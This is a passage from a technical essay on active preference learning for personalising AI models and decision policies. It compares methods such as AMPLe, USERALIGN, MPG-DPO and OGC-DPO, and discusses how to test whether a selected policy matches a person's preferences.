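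*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents AMPLe, a method that estimates the weights of a user with linear utility from pairwise choices. After each answer, AMPLe multiplies the probability of every weight vector that agrees with the answer by 1 − γ and all other probabilities by γ, a number below 0.5, then rescales them to sum to 1. If γ is 0.2 and the delivery robot's manager chooses B over C and B over A, the probability that B is the best policy is 57%. A wrong answer makes the user's true weights less probable but doesn't rule them out, so later answers can correct the error.

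This rule also ignores questions that everyone would answer the same way. Suppose the manager compares C with a policy that is just as fast but saves 0.10 less battery. Anyone who cares at all about the battery will pick C, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the weights. Yet the Bradley–Terry model with a sharpness of 10 gives that answer a 73% chance if the manager cares only about the battery and a 50% chance if the manager cares only about speed. Under that model, ten such answers would make the first kind of manager about 45 times as likely as the second.

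Minhyeon Oh and colleagues prove that with questions like this, the usual estimate can stay wrong no matter how many answers the user gives. In their example, the user never makes a mistake, but the software assumes that mistakes are common. The proof therefore shows that assuming the wrong sharpness is dangerous, not that every use of the Bradley–Terry model is flawed.

AMPLe picks each question to halve the remaining possibilities as nearly as it can. The researchers tested it on an assistant scored for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and on a summariser with three other objectives. Simulated users gave all the answers. About 10% of their answers were wrong for the assistant and about 20% for the summariser. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the estimated weights predicted wrongly:

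| Questions | Update rule | Assistant, 10 answers | Assistant, 20 answers | Summaries, 10 answers | Summaries, 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Bradley–Terry | 5.5 | 6.1 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| Halving | Bradley–Terry | 5.8 | 5.3 | 24.3 | 25.7 |
| Random | AMPLe | 11.0 | 5.4 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Halving | AMPLe | 4.0 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 5.8 |

With the new update rule, chosen questions beat random ones in every case tested. With the usual rule, chosen questions did about as well as random ones on the assistant task and much worse on summaries, though they were ahead on both tasks after 100 answers. When the weights estimated after ten answers were used to generate responses, those based on AMPLe's weights won 75.7% of comparisons with those based on random questions and the same update rule.

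The test favours methods that locate the weights precisely, because the researchers picked simulated users whose weights were close to the tie points of many questions. With four objectives, AMPLe needed up to 40 answers when about 10% of them were wrong. AMPLe also assumes that the user's weights are the same for every prompt, which would not be true of the person with the recipe and the rental contract.

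### USERALIGN: finding one good response

USERALIGN, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025), estimates the user's preferences from scratch for every prompt. It looks for the best response in a fixed pool of 20 texts or 40 images. It represents each text as 64 numbers from a pretrained network, or each image as 512, rather than by named qualities, and estimates how much weight the user gives each number. Five answers may be enough to show which of 20 texts is best, even though they can't determine 64 weights.

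Each question compares the response that currently looks best with the one that could beat it by the most under the weights still possible. This resembles the current solution strategy for finished policies. One version of the method allows for random mistakes in the answers and has a guarantee, but it needs too many questions. The version the researchers recommend treats every answer as correct and removes all weights that contradict it. If no weights are left, it uses the ones that fit the answers best. This seems a reasonable risk when a mistake would only leave the user with a second-best recipe.

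The researchers tested USERALIGN on 960 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Some played a character from a short description, and the others followed their own taste. Half the participants answered questions chosen by USERALIGN, and the other half compared random pairs. Everyone then compared the selected response with the model's default response, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often the selected response won:

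| Task | Answers | Random questions (%) | Chosen questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, playing a character | 5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |
| Food, playing a character | 10 | 78.3 | 89.2 |
| Food, own taste | 5 | 73.3 | 79.2 |
| Food, own taste | 10 | 76.7 | 85.8 |
| Images, playing a character | 10 | 75.6 | 81.7 |
| Images, playing a character | 20 | 81.5 | 90.0 |
| Images, own taste | 10 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
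| Images, own taste | 20 | 79.2 | 82.4 |

A response picked at random from the pool won 42% to 47% of the time. For food, asking five random questions raised this to over 70%, and choosing the questions well added another 6 to 11 percentage points, so asking any questions at all made the biggest difference. In every setting, though, half as many well-chosen questions did at least as well as the full number of random ones.

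The standard errors are about 3 to 4 percentage points, so the small advantage for images and own taste could be due to chance. Averaged over the four settings with the larger number of questions, the advantage is about 8 points, which is more than three times its standard error. This is good evidence from real people that the selected response beat the default, but it doesn't show that the response was the person's favourite in the pool. A patient user could find that favourite among 20 texts with 19 comparisons. USERALIGN also learns nothing it can use for the next prompt.

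### MPG-DPO: skipping questions that past answers settle

A program's estimate of which of two responses a user prefers can be very uncertain even when the user's earlier answers imply which is better. Asking about that pair wastes a question. MPG-DPO, the method in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), avoids such questions by using a preference cone to choose which comparisons to request while it trains a model with DPO.

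Each answer gives a direction, which is the preferred option's scores minus the other option's. For the delivery robot, "B over C" gives (0.20, −0.20) and "B over A" gives (−0.10, 0.30). If utility is linear, the software can scale and add these improvements, much as sieving does. The preference cone contains every change that it can build this way:

a × (0.20, −0.20) + b × (−0.10, 0.30), where a and b are at least 0

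Moving from D to B changes the scores by (0.45, −0.35), which is the result for a = 2.5 and b = 0.5, so the two answers imply that the manager prefers B to D. Neither the change from A to C nor the change from C to A is in the cone, so the answers don't determine which of those two the manager prefers.

The cone can also be described using weights. After the two answers, the weight on speed can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75, and a change is in the cone if it doesn't lower utility at either end of that range. With more objectives, the software checks a list of extreme weight vectors instead of two ends.

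For each prompt, MPG-DPO generates eight responses and predicts their scores, with a margin for error. It removes a response if another is better at every extreme weight vector, even after allowing for the error. In the robot example, comparison with B removes the other five policies and leaves no question to ask, whereas a rule that halves the range of weights would still require a question about A and C. Suppose the company also trains policy G, which scores (0.90, 0.38). B and G both remain, because B is better by 0.035 at a weight of 0.5 and G is better by 0.008 at 0.75. When several such pairs remain, MPG-DPO shows the user the pair for which the smaller of these two leads is largest.

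A wrong answer can do more lasting harm here than in AMPLe. The software rejects an answer only if every extreme weight vector conflicts with it by more than a set margin. Any wrong answer it accepts adds a false direction to the cone, and the software may then skip other comparisons because it treats them as settled. Zhang and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the share of questions about responses the cone rules out falls towards zero, but this holds even if the cone misrepresents the user.

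No person answered questions in the experiments. The language model Kimi-K3 took the user's place, and another model scored each response for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. These are results for one of the three models trained, Qwen2.5-7B, with the same number of questions for every method:

| Method | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO without a selection rule | 59.0 |
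| Most informative question about the weights | 59.2 |
| MPG-DPO without removing responses | 58.9 |
| MPG-DPO with random pairs from the remaining responses | 59.0 |
| MPG-DPO with a fixed "more is better" cone | 59.2 |
| Full MPG-DPO | 60.7 |

The full method's lead is small but larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.2 to 0.3 points. Oddly, removing any one part eliminated nearly all the benefit. When Kimi-K2.6 scored the responses instead, the win rate rose to 61.7%. Better scores may explain this, but Kimi-K2.6 also came from the same model family as the simulated user and may have had similar preferences.

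To test personalisation, the researchers had three other language models take turns as the user. MPG-DPO beat ordinary DPO on the same benchmark by 1.4, 0.6 and 1.5 points. The models weren't told to prefer unusual trade-offs, so this is weak evidence that the method can fit one particular person. The method also used three passes through a set of training prompts, which is probably far more questions than anyone would answer in a session.

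### Asking about one quality at a time

Questions about a single quality, such as "Which response is more harmless?", don't reveal how much the user would give up for it. They are useful for training a model that does well on every objective, which is the goal of Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*. Their method, OGC-DPO, decides both which pair of responses to ask about and which quality. It gives each possible question the score

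|q − p| × novelty

where q is the probability that the model being trained currently gives to the first response being better, and p is the estimated probability that someone judging only that quality would agree. Novelty is high if the answer would change the model in a direction that earlier answers about the same quality haven't covered.

Suppose q is 0.9, while p is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. An answer about helpfulness would probably confirm what the model already does, so the software asks about harmlessness. If q and p are both 0.5, the score is zero even though the answer is completely uncertain. That makes sense for finding mistakes in the model, but such close calls are often worth asking about when the goal is to learn a user's trade-offs.

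In the tests, reward models gave 1,800 answers for each training run. The researchers trained three models on each of three datasets, with two, four or five objectives. OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine combinations. Its lead was clear for Qwen3.5-9B on the dataset with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness (10.72 against 9.37 for random questions), but tiny for the same model with five objectives (69.55 against 69.46).

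Some earlier methods treat disagreement between objectives as noise and discard the pairs where it occurs. Discarding these pairs lowered OGC-DPO's average reward in all nine combinations. With two objectives, the objectives disagreed on 50% to 60% of the pairs OGC-DPO selected.

With this method, someone else still has to make the final choice. The method weights all objectives equally when it combines the training updates, so a user who cares much more about brevity would have to express that preference in some other way.

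### Are chosen questions better than random ones?

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the case for random questions in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, using either random pairs or pairs chosen by an active method. The active method first picks the prompts for which the model's output is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. Other models, from a small reward model to GPT-5, judged the pairs. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting version in 54.7% of comparisons when trained on random pairs and 49.0% when trained on actively chosen ones. Active selection also took 20 times as long per round, about three minutes instead of nine seconds.

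Active selection's one apparent benefit was that it prevented damage to Gemma-2B when training it to be harmless. Random selection sometimes ruined the model, lowering its average accuracy on general tests by about 10 percentage points. But on a general instruction-following task, active selection lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 9 points, while random selection raised it by 1. Each setting had only three runs, so one ruined model can produce either result.

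The win rates can be misleading. In one run, Gemma-2B ended up giving only empty responses, which a person would have noticed at the first question, yet its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%.

Giyeong Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, which selects pairs with a large predicted difference. That is nearly the opposite of asking about close calls, so their result doesn't count against every way of choosing questions. Later results partly support theirs. Zhang and colleagues found the same active method only 0.1 points better than ordinary DPO for Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval 2. Vu and colleagues found that random questions beat two other active methods on average reward for all three models with two objectives. Both groups report that their own method beats random selection, but they also designed the tests.

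The purpose of the questions probably explains much of the disagreement. A random sample already covers most of what a model needs to learn when thousands of answers train the whole model, but when one person gives ten answers, each wasted question is a tenth of the total. USERALIGN's results with real people support choosing questions carefully when one person answers only a few, although PASTEL, which evolves small decision trees, did about as well with random questions. None of these experiments trained a model with more than 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about DPO on the largest current models. Avoiding one wasted question would not justify making a user wait three minutes at the screen.

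### Does a model follow the requested weights?

Even a perfect estimate of the weights is useless if the model doesn't follow them. A request for 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness sets an exchange rate between the two scores, not the ratio the scores should have. The best response may be the same for many weights, just as the robot should follow B at both 0.55 and 0.70. On a prompt where the objectives don't conflict, changing the weights may have no effect.

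This makes many published examples hard to interpret. In one from *One Model for All* (2026), a model with weights of 0.91 on harmlessness and 0.09 on helpfulness was asked for the identity of the comic-book hero Green Arrow. It gave the right name, which is neither harmful nor unhelpful. An example in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) is more revealing. When asked for a sexually explicit scene, the model refused outright with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, but with equal weights it refused and offered to help with a romantic scene instead. On a harmless request for advice, only the tone and emphasis changed.

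*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a better test, which uses only prompts where the more helpful of two responses is also the less safe one. The researchers score responses against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and train the model on the responses with the highest scores. Changing the rubric's weights controlled the balance between helpfulness and harm more precisely than written principles did. The weights on helpfulness and political lean also worked largely independently.

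In other tests, the weights worked badly or even had the opposite of the intended effect. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on training language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of a workflow. The score for correct syntax was 0.926 when three kinds of quality had equal weights, but it fell to 0.662 when syntax got 60% of the weight. This was probably because training drifted towards simpler output whatever the weights were.

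Weights in a prompt can also fail because the model was trained on the wrong mix of weights. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same training left the model with a narrow range of trade-offs, and training on more extreme weights restored the range. Since nobody knows in advance which weights will be difficult, their method keeps shifting the training towards the ones the model currently handles worst.

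Another approach steers the model while it writes. In an example from *MATO* (2026), the request weights evidence at 0.2 and implications at 0.8. The estimated score for implications soon overtakes the score for evidence and stays higher. But the method is meant to raise these same estimates, so they can't show whether a reader would notice the difference.

A simple measure is rank correlation, which checks whether giving an objective more weight tends to raise its score. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) applies it to policies that aren't language models. The correlation was strongly positive for the game Tetris, but weaker or even negative in other tasks. A high correlation is necessary for useful control but doesn't guarantee it. If the robot's speed score rose only from 0.64 to 0.68 as the requested weight went from 0 to 1, the correlation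 would be perfect, but the weight would be almost useless for controlling speed.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures two kinds of error: changing the requested quality by too much or too little, and changing qualities the user didn't mention. For example, a model asked for simpler text might also make it much shorter. Such side effects were common even in the strong models of the time. Further training with reinforcement learning reduced the overall error but did not remove the side effects.

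Developers can check for these problems before they rely on a user's estimated weights. They can request a range of weights on prompts where the objectives conflict, score the responses and calculate the regret at the user's own weights. Suppose the robot's manager has a weight of 0.6, but a request for 0.6 produces C and a request for 0.7 produces B. The software should request 0.7, because the manager wants policy B. Selecting from a pool avoids this problem because the software scores finished responses, so the model doesn't need to follow any weights.

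## Testing whether the selected policy matches the person's preferences

Once the software has selected a policy, someone should check that it suits the decision maker. With a simulated user this is easy, because the researchers chose the user's weights and can calculate the regret exactly. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so tests with people have to be indirect. These are the main ones:

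| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regret with simulated users | How much utility the method loses if people behave as assumed | Real people may behave differently |
| Distance between estimated and true weights | Whether the estimate would also suit future policies | Whether the error changes today's selection |
| Accuracy on held-out queries | Whether the estimate predicts new answers | Whether the errors concern the best policies |
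| Direct choice between two recommended policies | Which method served the person better | A third policy that the person would prefer to both |
| Repeat sessions | Whether the person's answers last | Whether a new answer is a mistake or a change of mind |
| Satisfaction | Whether the person accepts the result | Better policies that the person never saw |

### Why a wrong weight can select the right policy

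Suppose the delivery robot's manager has a true weight of 0.51 on speed, so the best policy is B. Here are three possible estimates of that weight, with the number of the 15 pairs of policies that each estimate puts in the right order:

| Estimated weight | Error | Pairs in the right order | Policy selected | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 14 | C | 0.004 |
| 0.74 | 0.23 | 11 | B | 0 |
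| 0.76 | 0.25 | 10 | A | 0.096 |

The estimate of 0.74 is far from the true weight and gets four pairs wrong, but it selects the right policy because B is best for every weight between 0.5 and 0.75. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) calls a range like this an equivalence region, since all the weights in it lead to the same behaviour. The estimate of 0.49 is much closer but selects the wrong policy, at a loss the manager would hardly notice. The first two measures barely change between estimates of 0.74 and 0.76, but the regret jumps from 0 to 0.096.

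If the company only has to choose among these six policies, regret is the measure that matters. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) makes a similar argument about robots that learn from comparisons. Many different weights can produce the same behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues therefore judge an estimate of the weights by its consequences, such as whether it ranks the robot's possible movements in the right order.

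*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out that a low regret applies only to the policies and situations tested. If the company later trains policy G, with scores of 0.90 and 0.38, it will select G instead of B based on the estimate of 0.74, and the regret will rise from 0 to 0.033. This is why Zilberstein and colleagues care more about the weights.

They also show when the two measures agree. Suppose the company could supply every profile whose squared scores add up to 1. The regret from using the estimated weights would then be

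regret = ½ ‖û − u‖²

where u is the list of true weights and û the list of estimated ones, both scaled to length 1. For true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and an estimate of 0.5 for each, this gives 0.019. Halving the distance cuts the regret to a quarter, so small errors cost very little when the range of policies is this complete. A short list of policies has gaps, and a small error can then push the selection across one.

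*Do We Use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2022) reviews the measures that researchers use to evaluate robots that learn from people. Most fall into two classes, and the paper identifies cases in which each class fails to indicate how good the robot's behaviour is. Reporting several measures is therefore safer.

### Giving people a preference to express

Researchers can calculate an error with real participants by assigning them preferences, as in the job-offer study. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *CRED* with 25 people and two robot tasks. In one, a robot arm carried coffee across a table and participants had to keep it away from electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. The CRED method generates new surroundings, such as a different arrangement of objects, to make each comparison more informative.

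Each person answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The researchers then measured the correlation between the learned rewards and the intended ones, where 1 is perfect. For the coffee task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 and 0.51 with the other two methods. For the delivery task, it was 0.78 with CRED and 0.57 and 0.38 with the others. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier and less tiring.

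This tests whether a person can convey a given preference in six answers. It doesn't test whether they can work out what they want, which is the harder part of the problem. The intended preference was also more exact than the instructions. In the coffee task, the researchers gave electronics a weight of −2 and route length a weight of −1. Someone told to avoid electronics could reasonably care less about route length than that, and the measure would count the difference as an error.

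### Held-out queries in the heart-transplant study

The usual test of an estimate of a person's own preferences is whether it predicts their answers to questions that weren't used to make it. Zilberstein and colleagues used this test in their study of heart-transplant policies, which had six objectives: years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance each heart travels.

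The researchers recruited people through academic communities, and 26 finished. They answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74, before the software considered its estimate precise enough. Each person then answered 10 random held-out queries. The table shows how many of those answers the estimates predicted:

| Tolerance | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
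| 0 | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

With a tolerance of 0, the estimate has to favour the option the person picked to count as correct. When the person answered "too close to call", it counts as correct only if the two estimated utilities are exactly equal, which almost never happens. The 12 such answers were therefore nearly certain to count as errors, so it is reasonable to report the results without them as well.

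A tolerance of 0.1 also counts a wrong prediction as correct if the estimate favours the option the person rejected by no more than 0.1. This allows for mistakes about near-ties, which matter little, but it makes the test much easier to pass. An estimate that gave every option almost the same utility would score 100%. If the estimated weight for the delivery robot were 0.5, the estimate could be wrong on only 3 of the 15 pairs with a tolerance of 0.1. The 75.8% and 80.0% are therefore more informative than the 93.6%.

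Random guessing is a low standard for comparison, since it would get about half the answers right. Some random pairs have an option that nearly everyone would pick, so equal weights might predict many answers without asking the person anything. The study doesn't report the accuracy of equal weights, so it is hard to tell how much the 40 questions helped.

Ten queries are also too few to judge the estimate's accuracy for any one person. An estimate that is right 76% of the time would get nine or ten of the ten queries right for about 27% of people and five or fewer right for about 7%. The average over 26 people is more reliable, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

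Half of the participants had explained some of their choices in writing, so the researchers tested whether a language model could use these explanations to predict the answers better. One version received the person's earlier answers and explanations, and another also received the estimated weights. A third used the linear estimate when it clearly favoured one option and the language model otherwise. The linear estimate alone predicted 82.3% of these people's held-out answers. The table shows the figures for the three versions:

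| Version | GPT-5.4 mini | Mistral 7B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and explanations | 64.6% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| With the weights added | 72.3% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Language model for close calls only | 74.6% | 77.7% | 77.7% |

The explanations didn't help any of the three models beat the linear estimate. This gives some support to linear utility, since a language model could in principle use a threshold that someone mentions. But 13 people gave only 130 held-out answers, so the difference between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers. Two of the three models are small, and a stronger one might do better.

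The biggest gap in the evidence is that the researchers excluded another 22 people who quit, after 8.3 questions on average. Nearly half of those who began therefore never received an estimate. They may have been busy or found the trade-offs confusing, and if they were confused, including them would have lowered the overall accuracy. A company with one decision maker can't replace a person who quits, so it needs a method that can make a reasonable recommendation after eight answers.

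### How consistent people are from day to day

Even a perfect estimate of a person's preferences can't predict every answer if the person's answers change from day to day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured such changes by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order.

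The larger of the two studies analyzed answers from 52 people. Nearly all of them gave the same answer every time when one patient was the obvious choice. On three questions that divided participants, people gave their own most common answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six questions.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. They had to confirm each choice in a window, and on the repeated questions they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer when their answer differed from their usual one. Answers changed more often when the two patients scored similarly under the person's estimated weights, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

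This limits what a held-out test can show. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, software that always predicted the usual answer would still be wrong on 14% of such questions. The person's own answers to the same question on two different days would match only about 76% of the time. The transplant study used random pairs, and many of them were probably easier than these, but some of its errors must have come from the participants and not the software.

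Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models would pick the same patient, over every possible pair. These are the averages for their linear models:

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| An invented person who always follows one rule | 90.3% | 89.3% |

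The last row is below 100% because 60 answers aren't enough to recover even a perfectly consistent rule. Models of real people agreed 6 or 7 points less than that from one session to another. Models of different people agreed only about 5 points less than two models of the same person. That gap would probably be larger if the comparison between people had not used all of each person's sessions, which made those models more precise. Still, an accuracy near 80% may mean that the software has learned what most people want and very little about this person. Reports of held-out accuracy should therefore also show how well another person's weights, or the average weights, predict the same answers.

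*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in a larger study of 404 people who completed at least three sessions of kidney questions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers then trained a model on each person's answers. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and estimated trade-offs both varied a lot than for the steadiest group.

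Some participants relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case the early answers are the better ones to use, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the late ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

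### Whose preferences the heart policy matches

Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a policy for allocating hearts, using the average of the 26 participants' weights. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. The hindsight optimum is the best allocation a computer could find if every future patient and donor were known in advance.

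| | Current practice | Most life years first | Trained policy | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant rate, poorer communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility under average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
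| Share of hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Most of the large increase from 0.66 to 0.95 didn't require any questions. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life reaches 0.92, so the questions contributed at most the final 0.03. That gain is still worthwhile because it closes about 30% of the remaining gap to an optimum that no real policy could reach, and it raises the transplant rate for poorer communities by more than 5 points.

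The shares also depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every utility would raise current practice from 0.66 to 0.84 of the optimum. The regrets would stay at 0.158 for current practice, 0.036 for the simple rule and 0.025 for the trained policy, so regret is a better basis for comparison.

These figures don't show that the policy matches any one participant's preferences. Participants gave life years an average weight of 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.17. For hard-to-match patients, the average was 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.16, so at least one person must have given them much more weight than average. Someone who cared only about life years would prefer the simple rule, and someone who cared only about distance would prefer current practice. The researchers could check how well the policy fits each participant without new data by calculating its regret under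 each of the 26 sets of weights. That check would still rely on estimated weights, so it would be more direct to ask each participant to choose between the trained policy and the alternatives.

### A direct choice between two recommendations

Johnston and colleagues ran this kind of test with policies for allocating intensive-care beds to COVID-19 patients. They randomly generated 25 policies, each a small decision tree that ranks patients by age and days of waiting. They then simulated the results using British data from spring and early summer 2020. Participants saw 14 numbers for each policy: the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. The software also used two measures of inequality between the age groups, but didn't show them to participants.

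The researchers recruited 250 people through Mechanical Turk and kept 193 after removing repeat attempts, implausibly fast answers and text that seemed to come from bots. Everyone answered 10 questions chosen by the robust method of Vayanos and colleagues and 10 random ones. Half the people started with the robust method's questions and half with the random ones, with three short puzzles between the sets to make them less likely to carry their answers over. The software used the same rule to make one recommendation from each set of answers. In the last question, each person chose between the two recommendations.

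About 20% of people had no preference, in some cases because the two recommendations were the same policy. Of the other 155, 94 chose the robust recommendation and 61 chose the one based on random questions. The robust recommendation's share was therefore 61%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper describes this as outperforming random questions by 21%, which is the gap of 33 people divided by 155 and doesn't mean that anyone's utility rose by 21%.

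This is good evidence that choosing the questions carefully helped. Random mistakes in the final choice would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. If 15% of those choices were mistakes, for example, the true share would be about 65%. The method also worked with real people, whose utility functions the researchers hadn't designed.

The participants finished in 6.5 minutes on average, or less than 19 seconds per question. Each question contained 28 numbers, so many participants probably looked at only a few of them. About half of the participants said they worked in healthcare, but the decision was hypothetical for everyone. The robust recommendation appeared on the left of the screen for 117 people and on the right for 76, which is more uneven than random placement would normally produce, so a habit of picking the left-hand option would have favored it. The researchers found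 no significant effect of position, but their test could have missed a moderate one.

### What a satisfied user may have missed

Johnston and colleagues do not claim that either recommendation was anyone's favourite among the 25 policies. They say that finding out would have required a full list of the person's preferences, which takes too long. But finding only the favourite is quicker. If a person's answers are consistent, 24 comparisons are enough to find it among 25 policies, and the participants had already answered 21 questions.

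They describe an earlier study that came closer to this standard. Forty people gave their preferences over 100 apartments, and each person then compared the apartments the software rated highly with the ones at the top of their own list. This takes a lot of effort, but it can reveal an option the software missed.

Asking people whether they are satisfied can't do that. Suppose the robot's manager has a weight of 0.6 and has seen only C and D. C is clearly the better of the two, so the manager may be happy with it and never learn that B exists. The traffic experts in Amsterdam took the same risk. People may also accept a computer's recommendation too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Johnston and colleagues suggest treating the recommendation as a starting point for refinement. In a test, it is better not to tell the person which policy the software selected.

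Dissatisfaction is more informative than satisfaction. A manager who rejects policy B after watching it run has probably noticed something that the scores don't measure, and the company should find out what it is.

### Order effects, anchoring and preferences formed during questioning

People may partly work out their preferences as they answer. The software may then predict later answers very well because its earlier questions shaped those answers.

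Order effects are the simplest case. Market researchers have studied them for decades in comparison surveys, which is why Johnston and colleagues randomised both the order of the two question sets and the sides of the screen. They found no significant difference between people who began with the robust questions and people who began with the random ones, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, they could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. They also compared only which recommendation people preferred, and a different order could have changed both recommendations without changing that preference.

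Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered far more than students with low ones, yet nearly all of them offered more for the better of two similar products. The researchers called this "coherent arbitrariness" because the answers were consistent with each other even though an irrelevant number had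 set their level.

The delivery company could cause the same problem by asking, "Would 0.30 more battery saving make C as good as B?" If the 0.30 shifted the manager's weight from 0.6 towards 0.7, the manager might answer every later question consistently with 0.7. Answers to held-out queries from the same session would then match the wrong weight. A second session that starts from a different number is more likely to expose the problem.

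But when the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the anchoring procedure in 2012, they found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with simple lotteries. Anchoring also mainly concerns questions that contain or require a number. Pairwise choices between real policies still show numbers, but the person doesn't have to produce one.

Another reply is that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find them, so their early answers are noisy and their later ones are better. The economist Charles Plott called this the discovered preference hypothesis. Some participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues fit this description, since their estimated trade-offs became simpler with experience. Others kept changing what they gave weight to, and for some of them the model's predictions got worse over time.

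In practice, the main concern is how much the selection depends on how the company asked its questions. If two reasonable sets of questions both lead to policy B, it matters little whether the manager discovered the preference or formed it while answering. If one set leads to policy A and the other to policy D, the answers don't yet justify choosing either.

### A test procedure

The following steps suit one decision maker and a finished set of policies:

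1. Agree on a tolerance before asking any questions. The manager should say how large a loss would matter in practical units, such as minutes per delivery, and the software can convert it into regret.
2. Simulate the whole session with invented managers. Include some who have thresholds and some who make frequent mistakes. If the regret is often above the tolerance, change the method before using a real person's time.
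3. Mix about ten held-out queries into the session, mostly about policies that the software might still select. Randomise the sides of the screen and allow "I can't decide" as an answer. Repeat three or four of these queries later with the sides swapped.
4. Compare the accuracy with that of equal weights, and check how often the manager gave the same answer twice. Report undecided answers separately. Guessing gets at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time, so a good score is only weak evidence, but a poor one is a reason to check the form of the utility function.
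5. Show the selected policy next to its strongest rival, the engineers' default and a few others from along the Pareto front, without saying which is which. With only six policies, show them all. If the manager prefers a different one, add that answer to the estimate and continue.
6. Play recordings of the finalists, because similar scores can hide different behaviour.
7. Hold a shorter session about a week later. Start with a different question, change the order, and don't remind the manager of the first result. Make a separate estimate from the new answers.
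8. If the two sessions select different policies, calculate the regret of each policy under both estimates and compare the larger of its two regrets with the tolerance.

Suppose the first session estimates the robot's manager's weight at 0.6, which selects B, and the second estimates it at 0.47, which selects C. B scores 0.012 lower than C under the second estimate, and C scores 0.04 lower than B under the first. If the company tolerates a shortfall of up to 0.02, it can install B without settling which estimate is right.

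If every policy exceeds the tolerance under at least one estimate, the company should show the manager the answers that changed and ask why. A reason such as "we now have a second charging point" justifies using the newer answers. Without a reason, the company can ask more questions about the policies in dispute, or choose the one with the smallest worst-case regret and set a date to review it. If the company tests the procedure on several people, it should also count those who give up and record which policy the software would have selected from the answers each of them gave before stopping.
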